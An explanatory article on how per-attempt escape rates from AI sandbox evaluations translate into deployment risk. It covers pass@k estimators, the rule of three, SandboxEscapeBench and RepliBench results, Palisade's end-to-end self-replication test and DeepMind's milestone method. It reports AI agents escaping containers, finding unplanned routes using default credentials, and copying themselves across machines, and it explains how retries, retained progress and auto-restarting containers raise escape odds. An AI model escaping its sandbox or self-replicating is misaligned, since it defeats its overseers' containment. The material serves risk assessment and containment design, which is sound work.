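# From escape rates in AI evaluations to the risk of escape in deployment

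## How a small rate per attempt becomes a large risk per deployment

An escape rate is the share of test runs in which an AI model reaches files, systems or networks outside the boundary its developers set. Evaluators measure this rate before the model goes into use, sometimes with as few as five runs of each task. In use, the model may have thousands or millions of opportunities to escape, so a rate that looks negligible in testing can make at least one escape nearly certain over the whole deployment.

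The models at issue are agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* as systems that work over many turns, calling software tools, changing files and other state, and adapting to the results. An agent that runs code can do damage by accident or on purpose, so developers put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Sandboxes predate today's agents. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) needed to run thousands of programs written by OpenAI's early Codex model, so they built a sandbox to stop those programs from altering the host machine, persisting on it, reading sensitive resources or moving data out. Moving protected data out of the sandbox, whether passwords or the model's own weights (the numbers that make up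 a trained model), is called exfiltration.

The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an escape evaluation as one that gives an agent a chance to break out of its boundary and measures whether it can. One example is SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks with deliberate weaknesses in containers, a common lightweight kind of sandbox. The benchmark's own paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), reports five runs of each model on each task.

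A containment design is the set of technical limits and responses meant to keep a model inside its boundary even if it misbehaves. In a May 2026 account of its own products, Anthropic lists sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic. It had found that asking users to approve each risky action instead was unreliable, because they approved roughly 93% of the requests. Some limits close a route completely. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an example from the same account: credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be taken from it. Other limits only make successful attempts rare, and Anthropic concedes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". With these limits, the risk of escape over a deployment depends on how many attempts the model makes.

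### From one attempt to many

Take an attempt to be one run in which the model could complete the unwanted act, and let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If a second attempt has the same chance and does not depend on the first, both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one succeeds, so the probability of at least one success is

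1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a deployment, n is the number of opportunities to escape, counted across all copies of the model, all tasks and all retries. An opportunity is an occasion when an opening exists and the model can reach it, so n can be far smaller than the number of conversations the model has.

Suppose p is 0.1%, or an average of one success per thousand attempts. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. It is not 100% because some batches of a thousand contain two or three escapes and others contain none. The chance of at least one escape passes 50% at 693 attempts and reaches 99.3% at 5,000.

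The expected number of successes is np, which for p = 0.001 is one at 1,000 attempts and five at 5,000. The table gives the probability of at least one success for several rates.

| Rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

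The repeated values along the diagonals show that the probability of at least one success depends almost entirely on the product np. When np is well below one, this probability nearly equals np. For example, a rate of one in a million over 10,000 attempts gives an expected 0.01 successes and a probability of 1%. When np is large, the probability levels off just under 100% while the expected count keeps growing. The probability never exceeds np, so np is a quick upper bound.

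Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used the expected count to forecast incidents from test rates. He gave several models 90 safety-related prompts, 100 times each at the lowest randomness setting. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers 1.26% of the time, or 1,262 per 100,000 queries; the figure for Google's small Gemma 3N was 5,361. When Broadwater also counted incoherent answers and failures to refuse, the GPT-OSS figure rose to 7,821 for the same model. The same calculation applies to escapes and is just as sensitive to definitions. Broadwater describes the multiplication as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries, but expected counts add up even when attempts are not independent, as long as p is the right average rate. The formula for the probability of at least one success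 does require independence, and that probability is what matters for an act that has to succeed only once.

A percentage also needs a unit, such as per attempt or per deployment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting over a stated deployment window. Its example of an acceptable limit is 0.1% for the entire window. A rate of 0.1% per attempt would reach that limit on the first attempt. To stay within it over 10,000 attempts, the rate would have to be about one in ten million per attempt. The paper also points out that a single deployed system can comprise millions of model instances, and that inputs too rare to appear in an evaluation may still appear in use.

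### Measuring success over several attempts

Up to a point, evaluators can measure the chance of success over several attempts instead of deriving it from the rate per attempt. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a programmer can run several programs through automatic tests and keep one that works. Chen and colleagues gave Codex 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

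The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to make 100 attempts at each problem and note whether any succeeded. Each problem then yields a single yes or no, and a repeat of the experiment could easily yield the opposite, so the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem instead and calculated what share of all possible sets of k samples would include a success. For m runs of a task with c successes, their estimator is

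pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator is the number of possible sets of k runs, and the numerator is the number of sets that consist only of failures. For a benchmark, evaluators apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because tasks differ in difficulty and a pooled rate would give a different answer.

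Say an agent escapes in 2 of 10 runs, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 56 ways to pick five of the eight runs without an escape. The estimated chance of at least one escape in five attempts is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% straight into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it is biased. Averaged over many repeats of the test, it underestimates the chance of at least one success, which in an escape evaluation means underestimating the risk. The gap between the two estimates shrinks as the number of runs grows relative to k.

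The estimator works only when k is no larger than m, the number of runs. With 200 runs, one can estimate pass@100, but an estimate for the 10,000 attempts of a deployment has to come from 1 − (1 − p)^n and depends on that formula's assumptions.

Reports on agents often include pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, alongside pass@k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced the measure. For independent attempts at one task, pass^k equals p^k, so it falls as k grows while pass@k rises. The two can differ widely for the same model on the same runs. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt; its pass@8 was 87% and its pass^8 was 44%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test on business workflows, Kimi K3 reached 93.89% on pass@20 and 17.60% on pass^20.

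A company that wants an agent to handle refunds should look at pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, because every failure affects a customer. For escape, the relevant figure is pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. An agent that escapes on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of escaping at least once in ten attempts, even though its chance of escaping on all ten is only about one in ten million. pass^k becomes useful for escape if it is applied to the sandbox instead of the agent. If the agent escapes on each attempt with probability p, the sandbox holds on all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which is exactly 1 − pass@k.

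### What a clean record leaves open

Often a test produces no successes, a result that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls a clean sheet. The pass@k estimator then returns zero for every k it can handle, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) cautions that this does not imply a true rate of zero.

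Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. If the true rate is p, the probability that m runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/m). For more than about 30 clean runs, this limit is close to 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators still require it.

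No success in 100 runs therefore still allows a rate of about 3% per attempt. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3% or higher, 100 runs would produce no successes less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3%. The 3% is also an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate could be zero. With only five runs, as for each task in SandboxEscapeBench, the approximation is inaccurate, and the exact expression gives an upper limit of 45%. These limits all assume that the test would have detected a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, presents the rule of three together with the question of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were.

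At the upper limit, 100 test runs would all come out clean 5% of the time. By the same formula, 100 attempts in deployment would then have a 95% chance of including at least one escape. A clean test therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a 95% chance of escape even in a deployment no longer than the test.

To rule out a large risk per deployment, a test needs many more runs than the deployment has attempts. Suppose a developer wants to hold the total risk of an escape to 1% over 10,000 independent attempts. The rate per attempt, p, must then satisfy (1 − p)^10,000 ≥ 0.99, so it can be at most about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that p is no higher takes about three million runs without an escape. Treating each block of 10,000 runs as one rehearsal of the whole deployment gives about the same number. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*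 (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a tester needs 299 clean trials to rule out a 1% rate at the 5% level, and 299 rehearsals of 10,000 attempts each come to 2.99 million runs. A 1% target therefore requires roughly 300 test runs per deployment attempt, whatever the size of the deployment. A 0.1% target requires about 3,000.

Nobody is likely to run such a test on agents. SandboxEscapeBench allowed each run up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so three million runs could use 7.5 trillion. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and demand other kinds of evidence. She does not dismiss tests that find no harm, but a similar number of prompts gives much weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Finding no harm in 458 prompts is ten times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but finding none in 520 prompts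 is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

These calculations require knowing how many attempts produced a zero result and what counted as an attempt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how AI developers report zero or near-zero results. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted challenge tasks, scored by pass@30. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of N attempts succeeded, with N between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge. Ten unsolved challenges could therefore represent anywhere from 50 to 300 failed attempts, and attempts at different challenges can't be treated as repeated samples from a single success rate. A reported "0%" may also be a small positive rate that was rounded down.

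### What the formula assumes

The expression 1 − (1 − p)^n and the run counts derived from it rest on four assumptions, each of which can fail. Some failures make the true risk higher than the formula gives and others make it lower, so no single safety margin covers them all.

- The success rate p is the same on every attempt. In practice openings differ in difficulty, and an average rate can combine some that the model nearly always finds with others that it never does.
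- The attempts are independent. Broadwater notes that shared model state or conditions on the server can correlate repeated outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a similar condition to the pass@k estimator: earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.
- Nothing responds to a failed attempt. A model may learn from the failure or pass on what it found, and a developer who detects the attempt may put a stop to further ones.
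- Test conditions match deployment. An escape evaluation typically tells the model to break out and supplies an opening, which measures capability; in use, the outcome also depends on propensity, meaning how often the model tries without instruction. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version the transport assumption: success probabilities in deployment must be no higher than those in the test. Their audit does not check it, and more runs of the same test would not check it either.

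## SandboxEscapeBench and RepliBench: measured escape skill over repeated attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n applies one success rate to every attempt, but some weaknesses are harder to exploit than others. SandboxEscapeBench shows how much the difficulty varies by testing models against 18 container weaknesses of very different kinds. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published it in March 2026.

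### The escape tasks

A container separates the programs inside it from the rest of the machine, but those programs still use the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or a careless setting in the software around it, can let a program escape. Security researchers have already documented every kind of weakness in SandboxEscapeBench. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which runs each container, and six concern the kernel. The weaknesses range from excessive privileges, a common mistake in quick developer set-ups, to kernel bugs that take several steps to exploit.

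The model gets a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights. It is told to escape but not which weakness is present. An escape counts only if the model submits the exact text of a "flag" file on the host, the machine outside the container. The host is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a model that leaves the container is still inside a second sandbox.

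During development, models found four routes to the flag that the researchers had not planned. Two of them used default login details for the virtual machine and bypassed the container weakness. The researchers closed all four. The UK AI Security Institute, in its summary of the first results, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, takes such a discovery as a sign of how easily gaps appear even in set-ups by security-conscious teams. A company that counts only the openings it knows about will undercount its model's opportunities to escape.

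A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5. Level 1 tasks were estimated to take a professional under ten minutes, and level 5 tasks one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently and largely agreed.

### Success rates by model and difficulty

The first version of *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* tested nine models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per run. The researchers soon added newer models and gave them 100 million tokens per run. The table below shows the share of runs that ended in an escape for nine of the models. The last column, counted from the paper's detailed results, shows how many tasks each model escaped from at least once. Each model normally had five runs per task.

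| Model | Tokens per run | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100M | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100M | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100M | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100M | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 |
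| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5M | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5M | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5M | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5M | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5M | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 4 |

Between them, the nine original models escaped from only ten of the 18 tasks. The paper's main text reports no escapes at levels 4 and 5, but its detailed results list two escapes by Opus 4.5 in five runs of one level 5 kernel task. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from all 18 tasks at least once. Its runs had forty times the token budget of the original runs, so the table can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of longer attempts.

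Only Mythos Preview escaped in the two level 4 tasks, both in the orchestration layer, and it did so in three of ten runs. It did far better at level 5, so the time a human expert needs doesn't reliably predict which openings a model will fail to exploit.

Some of the low escape rates reflect models that stopped early. GPT-5.2 scored well below the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped before using up its token budget, often after requesting proof of authorization. A different prompt could raise its escape rate without any change to the model.

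All of these figures are rates per opportunity, because every container in the benchmark has a weakness that allows escape, and nobody is monitoring for escapes. The weaknesses are all known, and correct configuration and timely patching would remove them. GPT-5's rate of 49% does not measure how often deployed containers have such weaknesses.

### Why a benchmark average is not a chance per attempt

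GPT-5 escaped in 49% of its attempts, and five attempts at each task got it out of 9 of the 18 containers, or 50%. The extra attempts added almost nothing because on 17 of the 18 tasks the model either escaped every time or never did. Treating 49% as the chance of escape on each attempt would instead predict at least one escape in five attempts with probability 1 − 0.51^5, or about 97%.

The calculation with 49% would be right if each attempt faced a weakness newly drawn at random from the 18. This might be roughly true of a cloud service whose customers all misconfigure their own containers in different ways. But suppose a company runs every agent in an identical container, which has one of the 18 weaknesses, and nobody knows which. GPT-5 then has about a 50% chance of escaping on its first attempt and about the same chance over five, because the later attempts face the same weakness and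 mostly have the same result.

The table shows how far pass@k, averaged over tasks, can diverge between four sets of tasks. In each set, a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time on average.

| Spread of success rates over the tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks always fall, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Most tasks are close to 0% or 100% | 50% | 62% | 70% | 76% |
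| Rates lie evenly between 0% and 100% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Every task has a 50% rate | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The second row uses a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, with both parameters set to 0.1. For a given average, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard. If the average is right, putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^n may therefore overstate but cannot understate the chance of escape from a fixed container with an unknown weakness.

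An average escape rate can also rank models differently from the number of tasks they solve at least once. GPT-5.4 Pro escaped in 68% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 64%, but GPT-5.5 escaped 15 containers at least once and GPT-5.4 Pro escaped 14. The gap is too small to show that either model is better at escaping, but someone with a single fixed container would care about the count. The benchmark's paper seems to mix the two measures. It says that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of samples and compares this with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is the share of tasks solved at least once. The detailed results give Opus 4.5 a success rate of 52% per run, whereas 56% matches 10 of 18 tasks.

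### How success grows with the number of attempts

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain why the average success rate over many tasks improves much more slowly with repeated attempts than the success rate on any single task. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Earlier studies had found that the average over many tasks instead follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the remaining gap by about the same factor.

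They examined existing records of language models solving 128 mathematics problems and of attacks on AI systems with 159 harmful prompts. Each problem and each prompt individually followed the exponential curve. The average improved slowly because a small share of tasks had extremely low success rates. After a few hundred attempts, all the easy tasks have succeeded at least once, and further progress depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero.

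The relationship has an exact form for large k. Let the density of tasks with success rate p be roughly c × p^(α−1) when p is close to zero, where c and α are positive constants. A small α means that many tasks crowd near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts as

1 − pass@k ≈ c × Γ(α) × k^(−α),

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is just another constant once α is fixed. With rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, α is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. In the table's second row α is 0.1, and ten times as many attempts remove only about a fifth of the unsolved tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the link runs both ways: under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this crowding near zero.

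The pattern did not hold for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Attacks on it succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed. With no group of very hard prompts left over, the average success rate rose faster than any power law.

Designers of a containment system need to know whether an escape route is impossible or only very hard. A five-run test can't distinguish the two, because both will usually produce five failed escapes. But a route that works once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in a million.

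### Predicting results beyond the number of runs

Five runs per task are too few to show whether GPT-5 could ever escape in the nine tasks it never solved. If its true success rate on all nine were zero, its pass@100 would stay at 50%. If the rate were 1% on each, there would still be about a 64% chance that all of the roughly 45 runs on these tasks failed. But with 100 attempts per task, GPT-5 would escape in about 63% of the nine tasks, and its overall pass@100 would be about 82%. The usual error bars don't reflect this uncertainty. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, the standard formula gives an error of exactly zero when a task's runs all fail or all succeed, which happened on 17 of GPT-5's 18 tasks.

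Adding more tasks would not solve the problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per task cannot by themselves determine pass@k for k greater than n, even with unlimited tasks. If a million tasks are each run once and half succeed, pass@10 could be anything from 50% to 99.9%. It would be 50% if half the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, and 99.9% if every task has a 50% success rate. Five runs per task would narrow the range but still not determine pass@10.

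Any forecast of pass@k at large k must therefore assume a shape for the spread. The most common method fits a curve to pass@k at small k and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method often predicts success rates above 100%. One reason is that it treats the points on the curve as independent measurements, although they all come from the same runs. Another is that the power law holds only at large k, where a small test has no data.

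Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, which they fit to the number of successes on each task. They also assign each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the task with the fewest attempts. GPT-5 succeeded in all 30 of its runs on the level 1 and 2 tasks. Under this rule, most of those runs would have gone to the nine tasks it never solved.

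They tested the method on data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, predicting from a small part of the data and comparing the predictions with results from the full data. The method's predictions came closest to the true values across models and datasets. An earlier method, which also fitted a beta distribution but first sorted the tasks into coarse bins, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. In an escape evaluation, this error would make a sandbox look safer than it is.

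The improved method has limits that matter for escape. It assumes that repeated attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, so it does not cover a model that learns from its failures. The 10,000 attempts per problem were too few to detect success rates below about one in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers need predictions for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger. The fitted curve may also have the wrong shape near zero, where no small test can check it.

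### More attempts or longer attempts

A model can make more attempts or work longer on each one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the two with PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with each run limited to T rounds of interaction with the environment. Ordinary pass@k does not specify T.

Whether several short runs are as likely to succeed as one long run depends on the task. If an agent searches at random and has a 1% chance of finding the opening at each step, ten runs of 30 steps and one run of 300 steps have the same chance of success, 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But if an exploit takes at least 40 steps to carry out, no number of 30-step runs will succeed, while a single run of 300 steps might.

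SandboxEscapeBench has tasks of both sorts. On one runtime task involving an excessive file-reading privilege, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the model must do a minimum amount of work and gains most from longer runs. On a kernel task in which the container can see the host's processes, successful runs used widely varying numbers of tokens, so repeated short attempts may work better.

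Averaged over tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Under this trend, going from 100,000 to a million tokens adds about as many percentage points as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Success on an individual weakness may not follow the average, and according to the benchmark's paper, a lack of successes at 100,000 tokens does not rule a weakness out. Longer runs and repeated attempts are both inexpensive. Many runs in the original tests cost about a dollar, so a thousand attempts at the same container would cost about $1,000.

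The researchers also told some models which weakness was present. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks and let it escape with far fewer tokens. GPT-5 improved only at small token budgets. Opus 4.5 evidently uses much of a long run to find the weakness, and attempts that share no information must each repeat that search.

With 100 million tokens per run, success on the harder tasks stopped rising, partly because models sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying an exploit and could then do nothing more. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs and 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 ended this way. A larger token budget cannot help after a crash, but a new attempt in a restarted container might succeed. The paper counts crashes as failures on the grounds that in a real deployment a crash would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. This reasoning does not hold if the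 system restarts crashed containers automatically and nobody investigates. In that case, Mythos Preview's 84% understates what it could achieve with retries.

A rate per attempt should therefore be reported with its token budget. If agents work for much longer in deployment than they did in the test, p changes, so increasing n in 1 − (1 − p)^n does not correct for the difference.

### RepliBench and copying from end to end

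RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at AISI published in April 2025, shows how much a pass@k score can hide. It tests skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines without human help. Its 20 task families cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

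*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes RepliBench's headline result: Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on pass@10 in 15 of the 20 task families. Pass@10 is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a task with a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt has a pass@10 of 50%. A family in which the model solves half the tasks every time and the rest never would also score 50%, but its average success rate per attempt would be 50%. Pass@10 alone cannot distinguish these cases. It does reveal skills that a single attempt would usually miss, since one attempt at a task with a 6.7% success rate fails 93% of the time.

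The gap between single and repeated attempts widens when a model has to complete several stages in a row. If four independent stages each have a 6.7% success rate, a model that gets one try at each stage completes all four about once in 50,000 runs. With up to ten tries at each stage, it completes all four about 6% of the time. A containment design that allows retries at each stage can therefore increase the risk about 3,000-fold.

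Models improved quickly on these tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations, with ten runs per task. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping access. The institute describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and judged that models at the time were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions.

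RepliBench scores each skill separately, but in May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. The agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start a working copy. The targets were easy, with one simple flaw each and no other defences. The Claude and GPT models had to copy a freely available model, Qwen3.5-122B, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own models' weights on their own servers.

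Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed the sequence in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.5 completed it in 16% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, in 81%. GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 85, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its 82 runs, and its success rate over all of them was 15%.

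Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%) and GPT-5 in none of 47, but 47 failures are still consistent with a true success rate of about 6%, so the test does not show that the two models differ. Retries raise Opus 4's chance of success considerably. Its estimated pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is 48%, although the runs used seven different wordings of the instructions and were not strict repeats.

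The stages again differed in difficulty. Qwen3.5-122B, which copied its own weights, gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it did not refuse. It completed the whole sequence in only 19% of those runs, mostly because the helper agent it started to do the copying failed to find the model files. Better instructions for the helper might raise the overall rate considerably, even if the model got no better at hacking.

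Copying also means that the number of attempts, n in 1 − (1 − p)^n, is no longer fixed in advance, because each success adds a copy that can make more attempts. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction, and it spread through three further machines in under three hours, with each copy attacking the next target. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-122B's copies succeeded in 6% of attempts on the third target. At that rate, a copy that makes 17 attempts produces about one more copy on average. If each copy makes more attempts than that, and targets as easy as these remain available, the number of copies will tend to grow.

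## Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests: what forty failed runs can support

Palisade's copying test ran the whole sequence from break-in to working copy, and GPT-5's 47 failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as about 6%. A tester can set a much lower upper limit by testing each stage separately and multiplying the results. Google DeepMind used this method in its 2024 tests of self-proliferation, the ability of an AI system to keep itself running and acquire resources without human help. In her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, DeepMind's Mary Phuong says the skills involved include setting up an email account and a Bitcoin address or building a product that people would pay for.

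### Splitting a long task into milestones

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) divided long tasks into milestones, subtasks that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. They put the agent in a prepared state at the start of each milestone, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and ran it several times from there. The estimated chance of completing the task is the product of the success rates. For three milestones,

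P(task) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2).

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 runs on average. A tester who makes 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. About 95 of those runs will fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. If the tester instead runs each milestone separately 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one success at both is 99%. This takes about the same total compute, because each run covers only part of the task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that splitting a task this way never increases the variance of the estimate, provided that the milestones are necessary steps. In this example, the variance falls to about a tenth.

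One of DeepMind's tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each attempted every milestone ten times without human guidance and failed every time, for a total of forty failures per model.

Phuong and colleagues first treated every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely at each milestone, then updated on the failures. This method keeps the estimated chance of success above zero even when every run fails. After ten failures, the average estimate of a milestone's success rate is 1/12, and the product of four such estimates is about 1 in 20,700. The researchers reported a more cautious bound. Given their starting assumption, they were 97.5% certain that a complete trial's chance of success was below 1 in 2,700.

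Ten failed runs of the complete task would have supported a much weaker conclusion. At 97.5% confidence, they would rule out only success rates above 31%, and even forty such failures would rule out only rates above 8.8%.

The bound for Gemini 1.0 is now of historical interest. Phuong reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra within about three months, scored roughly 20% higher on most of DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests, and that a few weeks of deliberate effort to improve the models' performance added roughly another 30%. But the same arithmetic applies whenever someone tests a newer agent in stages and finds no successes.

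### What a failed attempt erases

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to a single trial. If that were the true rate, 1,000 independent trials would have a 31% chance of at least one success. This calculation also assumes that every trial starts from nothing, but an agent that fails at the third milestone may still have the files and accounts it obtained at the first two.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out how much this matters by considering two extremes. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. Let k be the number of milestones, p the chance of passing each one, and B the number of milestone attempts the agent can make, where a milestone attempt is one try at one milestone.

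Under full reset, the agent has to pass all k milestones in a row. With four milestones and 100 attempts, the winning streak could end at attempt 4, at attempt 5 and so on up to attempt 100, which makes 97 possible places. A streak at any one of them has probability p^4, so the chance of completing the task is at most 97 × p^4. In general it is at most (B − k + 1) × p^k. When B is much larger than k, this is approximately

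Bp^k.

Under full retention, the agent needs k successes anywhere among its B attempts, however far apart. There are roughly B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance of completing the task is approximately

(Bp)^k / k!.

Both approximations require many attempts and a small p. The full-reset formula also requires Bp^k to be far below one, and the full-retention formula requires Bp to be far below one, which is much stricter.

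The table applies them to four milestones with p = 0.001 and B = 100. Its middle row adds one save point halfway through the task, so a failure erases only the progress made in the current half.

| What a failure erases | Approximate chance of completion | Value for 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | Bp^4 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Progress since the halfway point | (Bp²)² / 2 | 1 in 200 million |
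| Nothing but the attempt | (Bp)^4 / 24 | about 4 in a million |

An agent that keeps its progress is about 40,000 times as likely to finish as one that has to start over, although its skill at every step is identical. More attempts widen the gap. With 1,000 attempts, the chance under full reset rises tenfold, to one in a billion. Under full retention it rises to about 1.9%. (The approximation would give 4.2%, but Bp is now 1 and the formula no longer applies.)

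For a task with several save points, the longest stretch between them largely determines the risk. If an agent passes each milestone with probability p, a stretch of m milestones takes on the order of 1/p^m attempts. With p = 0.001, a single milestone takes about a thousand attempts and a stretch of three takes about a billion. If a save point separates one milestone from the other three, an agent with a million attempts will almost certainly pass the single milestone, but it has only about a 0.1% chance of completing the task because of the stretch of three. A designer who cannot prevent every save point should therefore try to keep at least one long stretch free of them.

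Deleting a container after each failed run comes close to a full reset only if nothing useful survives elsewhere. A stolen password that still works, a file on a shared disk, a note in the agent's long-term memory or anything one agent passes to another lets later runs build on earlier progress.

### How many attempts forty failures cover

For the "Implement paper" record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many milestone attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They use a 97.5% confidence level.

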